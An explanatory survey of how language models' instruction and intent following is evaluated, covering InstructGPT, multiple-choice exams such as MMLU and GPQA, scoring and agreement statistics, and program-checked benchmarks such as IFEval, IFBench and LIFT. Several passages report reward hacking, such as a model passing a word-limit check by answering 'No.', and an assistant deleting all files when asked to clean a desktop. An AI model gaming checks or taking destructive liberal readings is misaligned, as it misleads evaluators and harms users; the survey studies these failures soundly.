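# Measuring how well language models follow human intent

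## What following intent means and how a response gets a score

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants that respond to typed requests, for example by writing an email, a summary or some code. How good a response is depends on the person's *intent*, which is what they want from the response, including what they imply but do not write. *Instruction following* is a narrower term that means doing what the request says. Researchers can test a model by giving it multiple-choice questions, by giving it instructions that a short program can check it followed, or by having people or other models judge what it wrote.

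Most tests measure whether a response meets the user's stated constraints and treat that as a proxy for whether it follows the user's intent. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) whose conversations give the model several conditions at once, defines instruction following as producing a response that satisfies the constraints the user specified. It counts this among a model's most basic abilities, arguing that it determines how well the output matches the user's intent. Much of the disagreement among researchers in this field is about how far that's true.

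### How user intent became a training goal

In 2022, OpenAI made following user intent an explicit training goal for a family of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) took this goal from earlier work on AI agents by Jan Leike and others and applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which differs from helping the person who typed the prompt. It might respond to a question with more questions, because a web page that opens with a question may continue that way.

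The remedy had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to requests, some from OpenAI's customers and the rest written by the contractors, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. Second, contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for the same request, and the researchers trained another model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Third, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust the first model so that its outputs got high scores from the reward model. Contractors preferred the new model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3, even when the new model was over a hundred times smaller.

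Ouyang and colleagues divided intentions into explicit ones, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful text. The implicit list is a little odd as an account of what users imply. Someone who asks for an email assumes many things about it besides that it won't be toxic, and a few users would be happy with toxic text. The list reflects OpenAI's own standards for an assistant as well as users' wishes.

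### The wording, what it implies, and the purpose

Intent can be divided more finely into what a request states, what it implies, and the purpose behind it. Suppose someone types: "Decline Friday's meeting in at most 80 words and give no reason." The wording sets a task, a length limit and a ban. The user also expects, without having to say so, that the email will address whoever called the meeting, be civil, and be ready to send, with no preamble from the assistant. As for the purpose, perhaps the sender has a job interview on Friday and doesn't want colleagues asking about it. An email that ends "call me and I'll explain" would meet every stated requirement but defeat that purpose by inviting questions.

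*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, makes nearly the same division. It separates a user's immediate desires from "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet, and from final goals. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. It also should not switch to another programming language. The match isn't exact, because Anthropic asks for some interpretation even of immediate desires. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.

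Following only the literal wording of an instruction can go badly wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the examples of King Midas, who got precisely what he asked for, and a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public account of intended model behaviour, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Gabriel calls the difference between what a person says and what they mean the "instruction-intention gap". He doesn't think closing it would settle what an AI system should do, since people can intend foolish or harmful things, so he also considers preferences, interests and moral values as targets.

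*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) divides alignment goals differently, into instructions, preferences and values. Its "preferences" include things like a well-organised format and a friendly style, which in the email example are part of what the request implies.

There is some evidence that unstated requirements cause trouble in practice. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a model operates a simulated device and has to find requirements that the user never stated. For example, a user who asks the model to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. This figure can't indicate how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the researchers, who work at the data company Labelbox,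 kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The results do show that a model can do what it was told and miss what the user expected.

A model may understand a user's intent and still fail to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, but three of the models answered only the literal content by default. If that holds more widely, measuring what a model understands and measuring what it writes require separate tests. What it writes also affects which responses people prefer. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants more often preferred responses from a model whose prompt drew attention to implied meaning.

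*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding without levels, using response distributions, which are the probabilities a model assigns to the various responses it might give. A model understands intent if two prompts with the same intent produce identical distributions and two prompts with different intents produce different ones. For example, "decline Friday's meeting" and "tell them I can't make Friday" should produce the same distribution of emails, and "accept Friday's meeting" should produce a different one. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be too strict. It is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that always accepted meetings it was told to decline and declined meetings it was told to accept would satisfy both conditions.

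The definition leaves out whether the response suits the person, whose purpose is often unknown. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the output. The grader usually doesn't know these things either. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what each user wanted and to skip requests that were too unclear. They acknowledged that a contractor reading only the prompt might infer something the user never meant.

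### One request, four instruments

Back to the email. Here are four possible responses to the request:

- "Thank you for the invitation. I won't be able to join on Friday. I hope it goes well."
- "Thanks, but I have a dentist's appointment on Friday."
- "See you on Friday!"
- "No."

A multiple-choice item can present these four and ask which is suitable. The item's author marks the thank-you email as correct in advance, the model picks an option, and a script compares its choice with the key. This costs almost nothing, and anyone can repeat it. The score reflects whether the model can tell a suitable email from unsuitable ones, though a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. It doesn't reflect what the model would write itself, and a model that picks correctly might still write 140 words of apology with an invented excuse. The item's author has also done some of the interpreting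 for the model by deciding that "No." is too curt to count.

The 80-word limit is a *verifiable constraint*, a requirement that a short program can check, in this case by reliably counting the words in the model's response. All four emails meet the limit, including the one that accepts the invitation. The ban on reasons is harder to check automatically. A program could search for "because", but the dentist email gives a reason without using that word.

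A person who reads the emails will immediately reject the one that accepts and the one that mentions the dentist. They will probably also object to "No.", though some readers would pass it because the request never mentioned politeness. People make these judgments well, but they are bad at noticing that an email runs to 84 words. Human readers also cost money, and a different reader next month may decide differently. A reader won't know about the job interview unless they made the request themselves.

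The last instrument is a *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares the responses of other models. The evaluator gives it the request, the email and some grading instructions, and it returns a score or picks the better of two emails. It can take account of tone, excuses and accidental acceptances, much as a person can, and it can grade thousands of emails in an afternoon. It can also misjudge them, and its mistakes then affect the other model's score. It has no more access to the sender's purpose than a hired reader. Evaluators can narrow its task with a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria written for that one request.

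Test designers often combine these instruments. *ComplexIF* uses a program to check explicit format constraints and a model judge for open-ended instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024, covering every kind of ability. Free responses appeared in 46.4% of the benchmarks and multiple choice in 40.0%. Exact matching against a known answer was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%, while 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings.

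### Picking an answer and writing one

Exact matching works when a question has one correct answer, such as "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?" An evaluator can give the grader that *reference answer* to compare with the response. The email has no single correct answer. If a suitable email consists of five phrases and each phrase has ten acceptable wordings, there are already 100,000 acceptable emails, too many to list, even before anyone reorders a sentence or leaves one out. Some are also better than others, so the grader has to rate how good a response is as well as decide whether it is acceptable.

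Multiple choice avoids the difficulty by changing the task. The model has to recognise a suitable answer among the options given, and it may do so by eliminating the bad ones. In a *generative evaluation*, the model sees no options and writes its own response. It has to decide on the content, tone and length, and the evaluator then has to interpret what it wrote.

How much this matters depends on what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to early versions of InstructGPT. About 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering, the tasks that suit automatic scoring. These figures come from one company's test interface several years ago, before most people had used a chatbot, and the mix today may be quite different.

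### Validity and reliability

Psychologists use the word *construct* for a quantity that a test can measure only indirectly, such as a personality trait. Following intent is also a construct. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. It depends on the claim someone makes with the score, so the same word-counting program has high validity as a measure of keeping to a word limit and much lower validity as a measure of following intent.

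*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks that go back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Scores from different tests of the same construct should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of other constructs less closely (discriminant validity). If a test of following intent ranked models exactly as a history quiz does, it would be hard to say what it added to the quiz. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

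*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The word counter is perfectly reliable. With people and model judges, the usual test is to have two graders label the same responses and see how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two graders who labelled at random would agree some of the time too. Chance-corrected agreement takes that out. The common measure is kappa:

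κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Say two graders mark emails "suitable" or "unsuitable" and each uses both labels equally often. By chance, they would both choose "suitable" a quarter of the time and both choose "unsuitable" another quarter, so p_e is 0.50. If they agree on 85% of the emails, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

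Now suppose nearly all the emails are fine and each grader marks 90% of them "suitable". Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.17. So an agreement rate means little unless we know how common each label was. Versions of the measure differ in how they estimate p_e. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own label frequencies, whereas Scott's pi pools the two graders' labels first.

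The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, before any correction for chance. If they were choosing the better of two responses and chance agreement was one half, their kappa was about 0.45. Agreement can be this low even when people work carefully, because two sensible people can want different things from an email. For many open-ended requests, there may be no fact about which response is better until someone specifies whose intent counts.

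### Four demands on a test

A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model needs a test that costs little per response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) attributes the appeal of program-checked tests to this need and to worry about bias in model judges.

Covering real requests is a separate requirement, because a test can be inexpensive to run and give exact scores even if hardly anyone makes the requests it contains. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

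Fidelity is how well a score reflects what people want, including what they imply and, when it can be known, their underlying goal. A test built from real customer requests has excellent coverage, but its fidelity is poor if it scores only the length of the responses.

Finally, a score must remain accurate when models are trained to raise it. Developers use test scores, or similar measures, as training signals, and a model may then learn to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench, a widely used program-checked benchmark, comes with a training set that uses the same kind of checkers as rewards, and that the benchmark's metric leaves out whether the response did the main task. A model trained only on the 80-word limit could score very well by answering "No." to everything. Reward hacking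 can also happen with human preferences once a reward model stands in for the humans. Ouyang and colleagues penalised InstructGPT during training for drifting too far from its starting point, to limit over-optimisation against the reward model.

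## The case for multiple-choice ability tests

A multiple-choice ability test is an exam in knowledge or reasoning. The best-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They chose questions that a script could mark against an answer key. Some researchers at the time wanted to score the text that models write, but Hendrycks and colleagues objected that such text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

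Multiple-choice tests appeal mainly because they are graded against an answer key. This leaves no room for a grader's taste, so two laboratories should get nearly the same score for the same model. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) makes the same case, noting that grading open answers can be difficult and subjective even for people. Marking also takes so little work that a test can include thousands of questions.

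### What the exams contain

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, enough to show which subjects a model is weak in. GPT-3 got 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, which is about what guessing would give. Online workers with no special training averaged 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using top scores from real exams and educated guesses where they had no scores.

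Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) created *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU. They ran eight fairly small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which was 42% of the set. They also added university-level science problems and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write extra wrong answers. Most questions now have ten options, so a guess is right about one time in ten.

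Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA ("Google-Proof Q&A"). According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), skilled and motivated people from outside the field got only 34% right, even with resources to help them.

These tests still depend on human judgment, because someone has to write the answer key. Experts reviewing MMLU-Pro found wrong answers in the key for 350 of the 8,051 questions kept from MMLU. For GPQA, expert assessments put the questions' "objectivity" at only 74%. But a key is public and fixed, so anyone who finds a mistake can correct it for every model at once, whereas there is no such record to check when a reader misjudges one email in a thousand.

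### Knowledge as a precondition

The exams are relevant to intent because a model can't give people what they want if it lacks the knowledge to fulfill their request. In one MMLU question, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model must pick the damaged blood vessel that explains it. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to explain the same case to a trainee in one paragraph. If the model doesn't know which vessel supplies the glands that control calcium, its paragraph won't give the doctor what they wanted, even if it is clear and suitably short.

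This is a good argument, but it shows only that a model needs the relevant knowledge to fulfill such requests, not that having the knowledge is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could correctly spell out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

The argument also matters more for some requests than others. An assistant doesn't need to know chemistry to decline a meeting, and more than half of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. An assistant with a search engine can also look up facts it never learned, which weakens the case for testing recall and strengthens the case for questions that are hard to answer by searching, such as GPQA's.

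### Two ways to score an answer

The method that takes less computation uses the model's probabilities without having it write a response. A language model assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The evaluator gives the model the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose these are 0.05, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens such as "The". The evaluator ignores the remainder, takes B as the model's choice and checks it against the answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way, usually with up to five solved examples before the question.

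Some evaluators instead compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length, and they may or may not show the model all the options first. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU in *When Benchmarks are Targets* and found that small changes like these, including to the scoring method, could shift a model's rank by up to eight places.

The other method is to let the model write and then find its choice in the text. For MMLU-Pro, the evaluator shows the model examples with step-by-step solutions that end with a phrase like "the answer is (C)". A program then searches the response for that phrase. If it finds nothing, it tries a second pattern, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random.

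Having a model write out its reasoning before answering takes more computing time, but it can improve the answer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly and 72.6% when it reasoned first. On the original MMLU, reasoning first raised its score by only 1.5 points, which suggests that those questions mostly test recall.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them on six models trained to follow instructions. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by the first method and 41.0% by the second. One reason is that chat models often begin a response with a word like "Sure", so the probabilities of the four letters at that point are a poor guide to the answer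 that follows. For Mixtral, the most accurate of the six, the mismatch was 9.0% and the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

When the methods conflict, the written answer is the better measure because it's what a user would see. It was also more stable in five of the six models when the researchers shuffled the options of opinion questions.

### How much of a score is luck

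Multiple-choice scores come with a simple estimate of sampling error. Each answer is right or wrong, so if a model's true accuracy is p, one answer has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. On a small MMLU subject with only 100 questions, the same accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so subject scores are much less precise than the overall score.

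The formula covers only the chance involved in which questions ended up on the test. If a model does better when the right answer is option A, or if a script misreads its responses, adding questions of the same kind won't fix the error. These two problems are the main objections to the tests' reliability.

### The order of the options

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo, a stronger model, ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on the letter, and it scored lower than LLaMA-30B when the answer was always A.

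Zheng and colleagues traced much of this to a preference for particular letters. When they removed the letters and had the models choose among the option texts, the imbalance usually decreased, but so did accuracy.

One remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter, and to average the probabilities. This quadruples the cost for four options. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe, which rotates the options for only a small sample of questions, such as 5%. It treats the observed probability of a letter as proportional to the model's general liking for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option:

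P(observed) ∝ P(letter preference) × P(belief in option)

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and its general preferences, estimated from the sample, are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing the first set by the second gives 1.0, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so the corrected choice is B instead of A.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) compared such remedies across 41 openly available models and 12 benchmarks. With no correction, moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe cut this gain to 9.6 points. A second method asks each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse, and picks the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. This method cut the gain to 8.2 points, and using both cut it to 5.3.

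Unlike PriDe, the reversal method also made rankings steadier. But part of that steadiness came from models consistently choosing wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that reordering also doesn't stop a model from recognising the correct option without seeing the question.

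Option order seems to matter much less for the best current models. Ok and colleagues also gave MMLU questions to three of OpenAI's closed models. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.6% of questions when the options were reordered, and on 1.7% when it got the same question again. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%. This qualifies the claim that anyone can repeat a multiple-choice result, because the model's answers may change even though the marking does not. If an evaluator runs a model like Luna twice, many individual answers will probably change, even if the changes partly cancel out in the total.

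### Finding the answer in the text

Letting models write brings back a small version of the grading problem, because something has to decide which option a response chose. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight small models on a corrected subset of MMLU. Four people read a total of 1,000 responses and recorded the chosen option, or noted that there was no valid choice. They almost always agreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.985. The researchers then measured how well automatic methods agreed with them:

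| Instructions to the model | Pattern search | Extraction model | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a set format | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| No format given | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Reason step by step | 0.84 | 0.90 | not usable |

The extraction model, xFinder, is a language model trained to pick out the chosen option. When the tested models reasoned step by step, pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of responses and gave an average accuracy of 57.6%. xFinder gave 60.3% on the same responses, so the 2.7-point difference comes entirely from how the answers were extracted.

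Requiring a set format nearly closes the gap but lowers accuracy. Average accuracy with the set format was 58.0% as measured by xFinder, 2.3 points lower than with step-by-step reasoning, and the drop in science and mathematics was 3.6 points. MMLU-Pro adopts a sensible compromise by letting the model reason freely and prescribing only the format of the last line. A model that ignores this format may lose points even when its answer is correct, so the score unintentionally measures a little instruction following.

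Extraction models have a more worrying fault. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the final line named another. Their human readers treated such responses as invalid, but the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. Given deliberately ambiguous responses, it often picked an option anyway, and it was usually the correct one, which suggests that it was partly answering the question itself. An evaluator who relies on such a tool has let a model judge back into the test, though one with a much narrower job than grading an email. (Answer matching, in which a model compares a freely written answer with a reference answer, gives the judge a somewhat larger job.)

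This is probably less of a problem with stronger models, since they follow format instructions better. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 5% to the model choosing no option and 1% to errors in extracting its answer.

### Scores near the ceiling

The reliability problems are mostly fixable. A bigger difficulty in 2026 is that the leading models get nearly everything right. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. By the middle of 2024, several companies' best models scored within about a point of GPT-4. MMLU-Pro separated the models again for a while. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 9 points on it, compared with about 1 on MMLU. MMLU-Pro also reduced the effect of prompt wording. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. *Farther the Shift, Sparser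 the Representation* (2026) has since added more wrong options to MMLU-Pro to make it harder.

GPQA scores are also near the ceiling. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions. Even on all 448 questions, a score of 96% would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the error is larger on a subset, so a rival that scored 97% might just have been lucky. Some of the last few points may also depend on errors in the answer key, in which case a perfect score would be a bad sign, because the model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key.

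The exams still separate weaker models. The eight that Molfese and colleagues tested averaged around 60%, so someone choosing a small model to run on a laptop can learn a lot from exam scores. A developer can also use the exams to check that training a model to be more agreeable hasn't damaged its knowledge. But nearly all the leading models now have the knowledge that these exams test, and a lead of a point or two is very little evidence of which one would write the better explanation for the doctor's trainee.

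## The case for instructions that a program can check

Multiple-choice exams can be marked automatically, but they don't measure a model's own writing. Evaluators can measure that writing and still mark it automatically if they use only instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued for instructions that a program can check in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced IFEval. It became the most popular test of its kind. They made the familiar objections that human judges are expensive and inconsistent and that model judges make mistakes. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, gives much the same reasons.

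Zhou and colleagues also blamed vague instructions. If someone asks for a funny tone, or for detailed reasoning that doesn't over-explain, the standard is unclear, and careful graders can disagree about whether a response meets it. IFEval avoids these disagreements by leaving such requests out. That makes sense if models that follow clear instructions also tend to follow vague ones, but IFEval can't show whether they do.

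### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Many of the constraints concern length, keywords or format, such as using exactly five bullet points or responding in JSON. Others are odder, such as writing everything in lower case or repeating the request word for word before answering it.

Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by taking simple tasks and adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. Random choice can produce illogical combinations, so they used a language model to find and remove them. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, because otherwise a tested model might do well just by recognising a stock phrase. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

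One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer in fewer than 487 words. The one-line sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the length, so a response that named someone else would also pass.

Even simple checks can go wrong. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. Models mark bold text with asterisks, so a program that looks for the exact phrase at the end won't find it, although any reader would say the model had complied. IFEval therefore has two ways of scoring. Strict scoring runs the check on the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring runs the check on eight versions of the response and passes it if any version passes:

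loose(response) = 1 if check(version t) = 1 for at least one t from 1 to 8

The versions come from three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. Each edit is either applied or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the unedited response.

The email declining Friday's meeting can have at most 80 words. If the model writes "Sure, here is your email:" before a 78-word email, the response has 83 words. It fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring, because the program can drop the first line. The loose result seems fair as a measure of whether the model kept to the limit, though a user who wanted an email ready to send might prefer the strict one. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an email that is too long. If the email itself has 84 words and opens with a six-word line of thanks, dropping that line brings the count down to 78. Zhou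 and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report the loose score alongside the strict one.

Checks also depend on the language. A program that counts words by looking for spaces won't work on Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Most of these tests are in English, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* has checking rules that account for the differences between English and Chinese.

### Scores per instruction and per prompt

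IFEval calls each constraint an instruction. It reports both the share of instructions the model followed and the share of prompts on which it followed all of them. Suppose a model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another. It followed three of four instructions, so its score per instruction is 3/4. It followed every instruction on one of the two prompts, so its score per prompt is 1/2.

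The score per prompt falls as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will meet all three constraints in a prompt only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The score per prompt is closer to the user's experience, since an email of the right length may still be useless if it's in the wrong language. The score per instruction is more useful to a developer who wants to know which kinds of constraint the model fails most often.

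Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, in 2023:

| Model | Per prompt, strict | Per instruction, strict | Per prompt, loose | Per instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models", which introduced IFEval, warns against comparing GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S directly because they differ so much in size. Its results are more useful for comparing scoring methods. Under strict scoring, counting the share of instructions followed, instead of the share of prompts in which every instruction was followed, adds about 7 points for GPT-4 and 13 for PaLM 2 S. Switching from strict to loose scoring adds between 2 and 4 points. A company's report of "85% on IFEval" therefore isn't very informative unless it specifies which score was used.

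### New constraints and much lower scores

By 2025, IFEval had become too easy. Even models small enough to run on a laptop, with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 constraints but not instructions in general. Their suspicion had some basis, because developers were writing training data to teach such constraints. Some of the training examples for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, were built from IFEval's own list.

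Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington created IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. They collected some of the constraints from people who use language models, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those that a program could check. The tasks come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. People then checked that each constraint suited its task.

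GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues interpreted this as *overfitting*, in which a model does well on cases like those it trained on but can't apply the skill to new ones. They argue that the kind of task and the scoring method were the same in both tests, and only the constraints had changed.

The drop from above 80% to below 50% probably exaggerates the overfitting, because the new constraints are also harder. Some were chosen to be difficult, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, or alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. A model that had never seen either test would presumably do worse on these than on an older constraint such as avoiding commas.

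The training experiments in the same paper are better evidence. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on more of IFEval's constraints, its IFEval score rose but its IFBench score changed much less. They also trained models on IFEval's constraints with different numbers from those in the test. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same numbers as the test. Both groups took the same test, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

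Some of the new constraints are also harder for a program to check. One requires the response to start with a verb. "Book" is a verb in "Book a table" and a noun in "Book sales fell", so the program has to analyse the sentence to tell which. Zhou and colleagues had already conceded that very few instructions are completely verifiable, and the problem seems likely to grow as test designers look for harder constraints.

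### Asking for the same thing in other words

Another way to look for overfitting is to keep IFEval's constraints and change the prompts slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They tested 46 models on IFEval++, which expands each of the 541 prompts into a set of ten "cousin prompts" that ask for nearly the same thing.

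One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to get a good night's sleep. Its variants, called cousins, are of three kinds. The first rephrases the request. The second adds another requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, but the program still checks only the original constraint. The third changes the constraint, for example to "around 450 words", or puts the same constraint in a different task. One language model wrote the cousins, and another used the checking code to look for faulty ones. In a test of this second model, it caught 898 of 900 prompts that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Although models helped make the test prompts, a program grades the responses.

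The metric, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes every prompt in a set of k:

reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

The score is the average over all the sets. GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms, from 95.9% on IFEval to about 78% for reliable@10. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%. The largest drop was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba.

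These drops are less alarming than they look, because passing ten prompts in a row is harder than passing one, even if the wording makes no difference. A model that had a 97.6% chance of passing each prompt, and failed at random, would also get 0.976¹⁰ ≈ 78%. Some of the drop therefore comes from requiring ten successes, and running the original prompt ten times would give a fairer baseline. The third kind of cousin is also harder to satisfy, because "around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400".

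A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that details matter. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, producing 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed. The second limit is looser, so a harder target can't explain the failures, though chance may explain some of them.

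Models also rank differently on reliable@10 than on ordinary accuracy. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B was 17th on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. The IFEval++ ranking may well be more useful for choosing a model to handle thousands of similar requests.

### Constraints on part of a response

IFEval and IFBench apply every constraint to the whole response, but people often want something in a particular place, such as a table in the second section of a report. *LIFT*, which researchers at AI21 Labs published in October 2026, has models draft a document from an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. It also includes content constraints, which specify what a section must discuss. The researchers added these partly because training on format checks alone had drawn models away from the main task.

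In one task, the model has to write about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must describe the origins of the event and explain its importance to the sport. It must also be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. A program can count the word and detect the language, but it can't check whether the section explains the event's importance. For that, *LIFT* uses a model judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B. The judge receives one criterion and only the text it applies to, and rates that text from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more counts as a pass.

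Using a judge gives up the main advantage of program-checked tests, which is that they don't need one. On 305 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.47. Most of its errors favoured the model: it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected. It did worse when it had to read the whole document, accepting 68 of the 78. Narrowing the judge's task clearly helps, but a judge that misses more than half of the failures will make models look better than they are.

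The researchers ran 17 models on the benchmark's 784 tasks. The strongest models handled section-level constraints easily but had trouble with constraints on the whole response. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the first kind of task and 0.71 on the second, and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 0.95 and 0.84. The number of constraints doesn't explain the gap, because all but one model still did significantly worse with constraints on the whole response when the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer.

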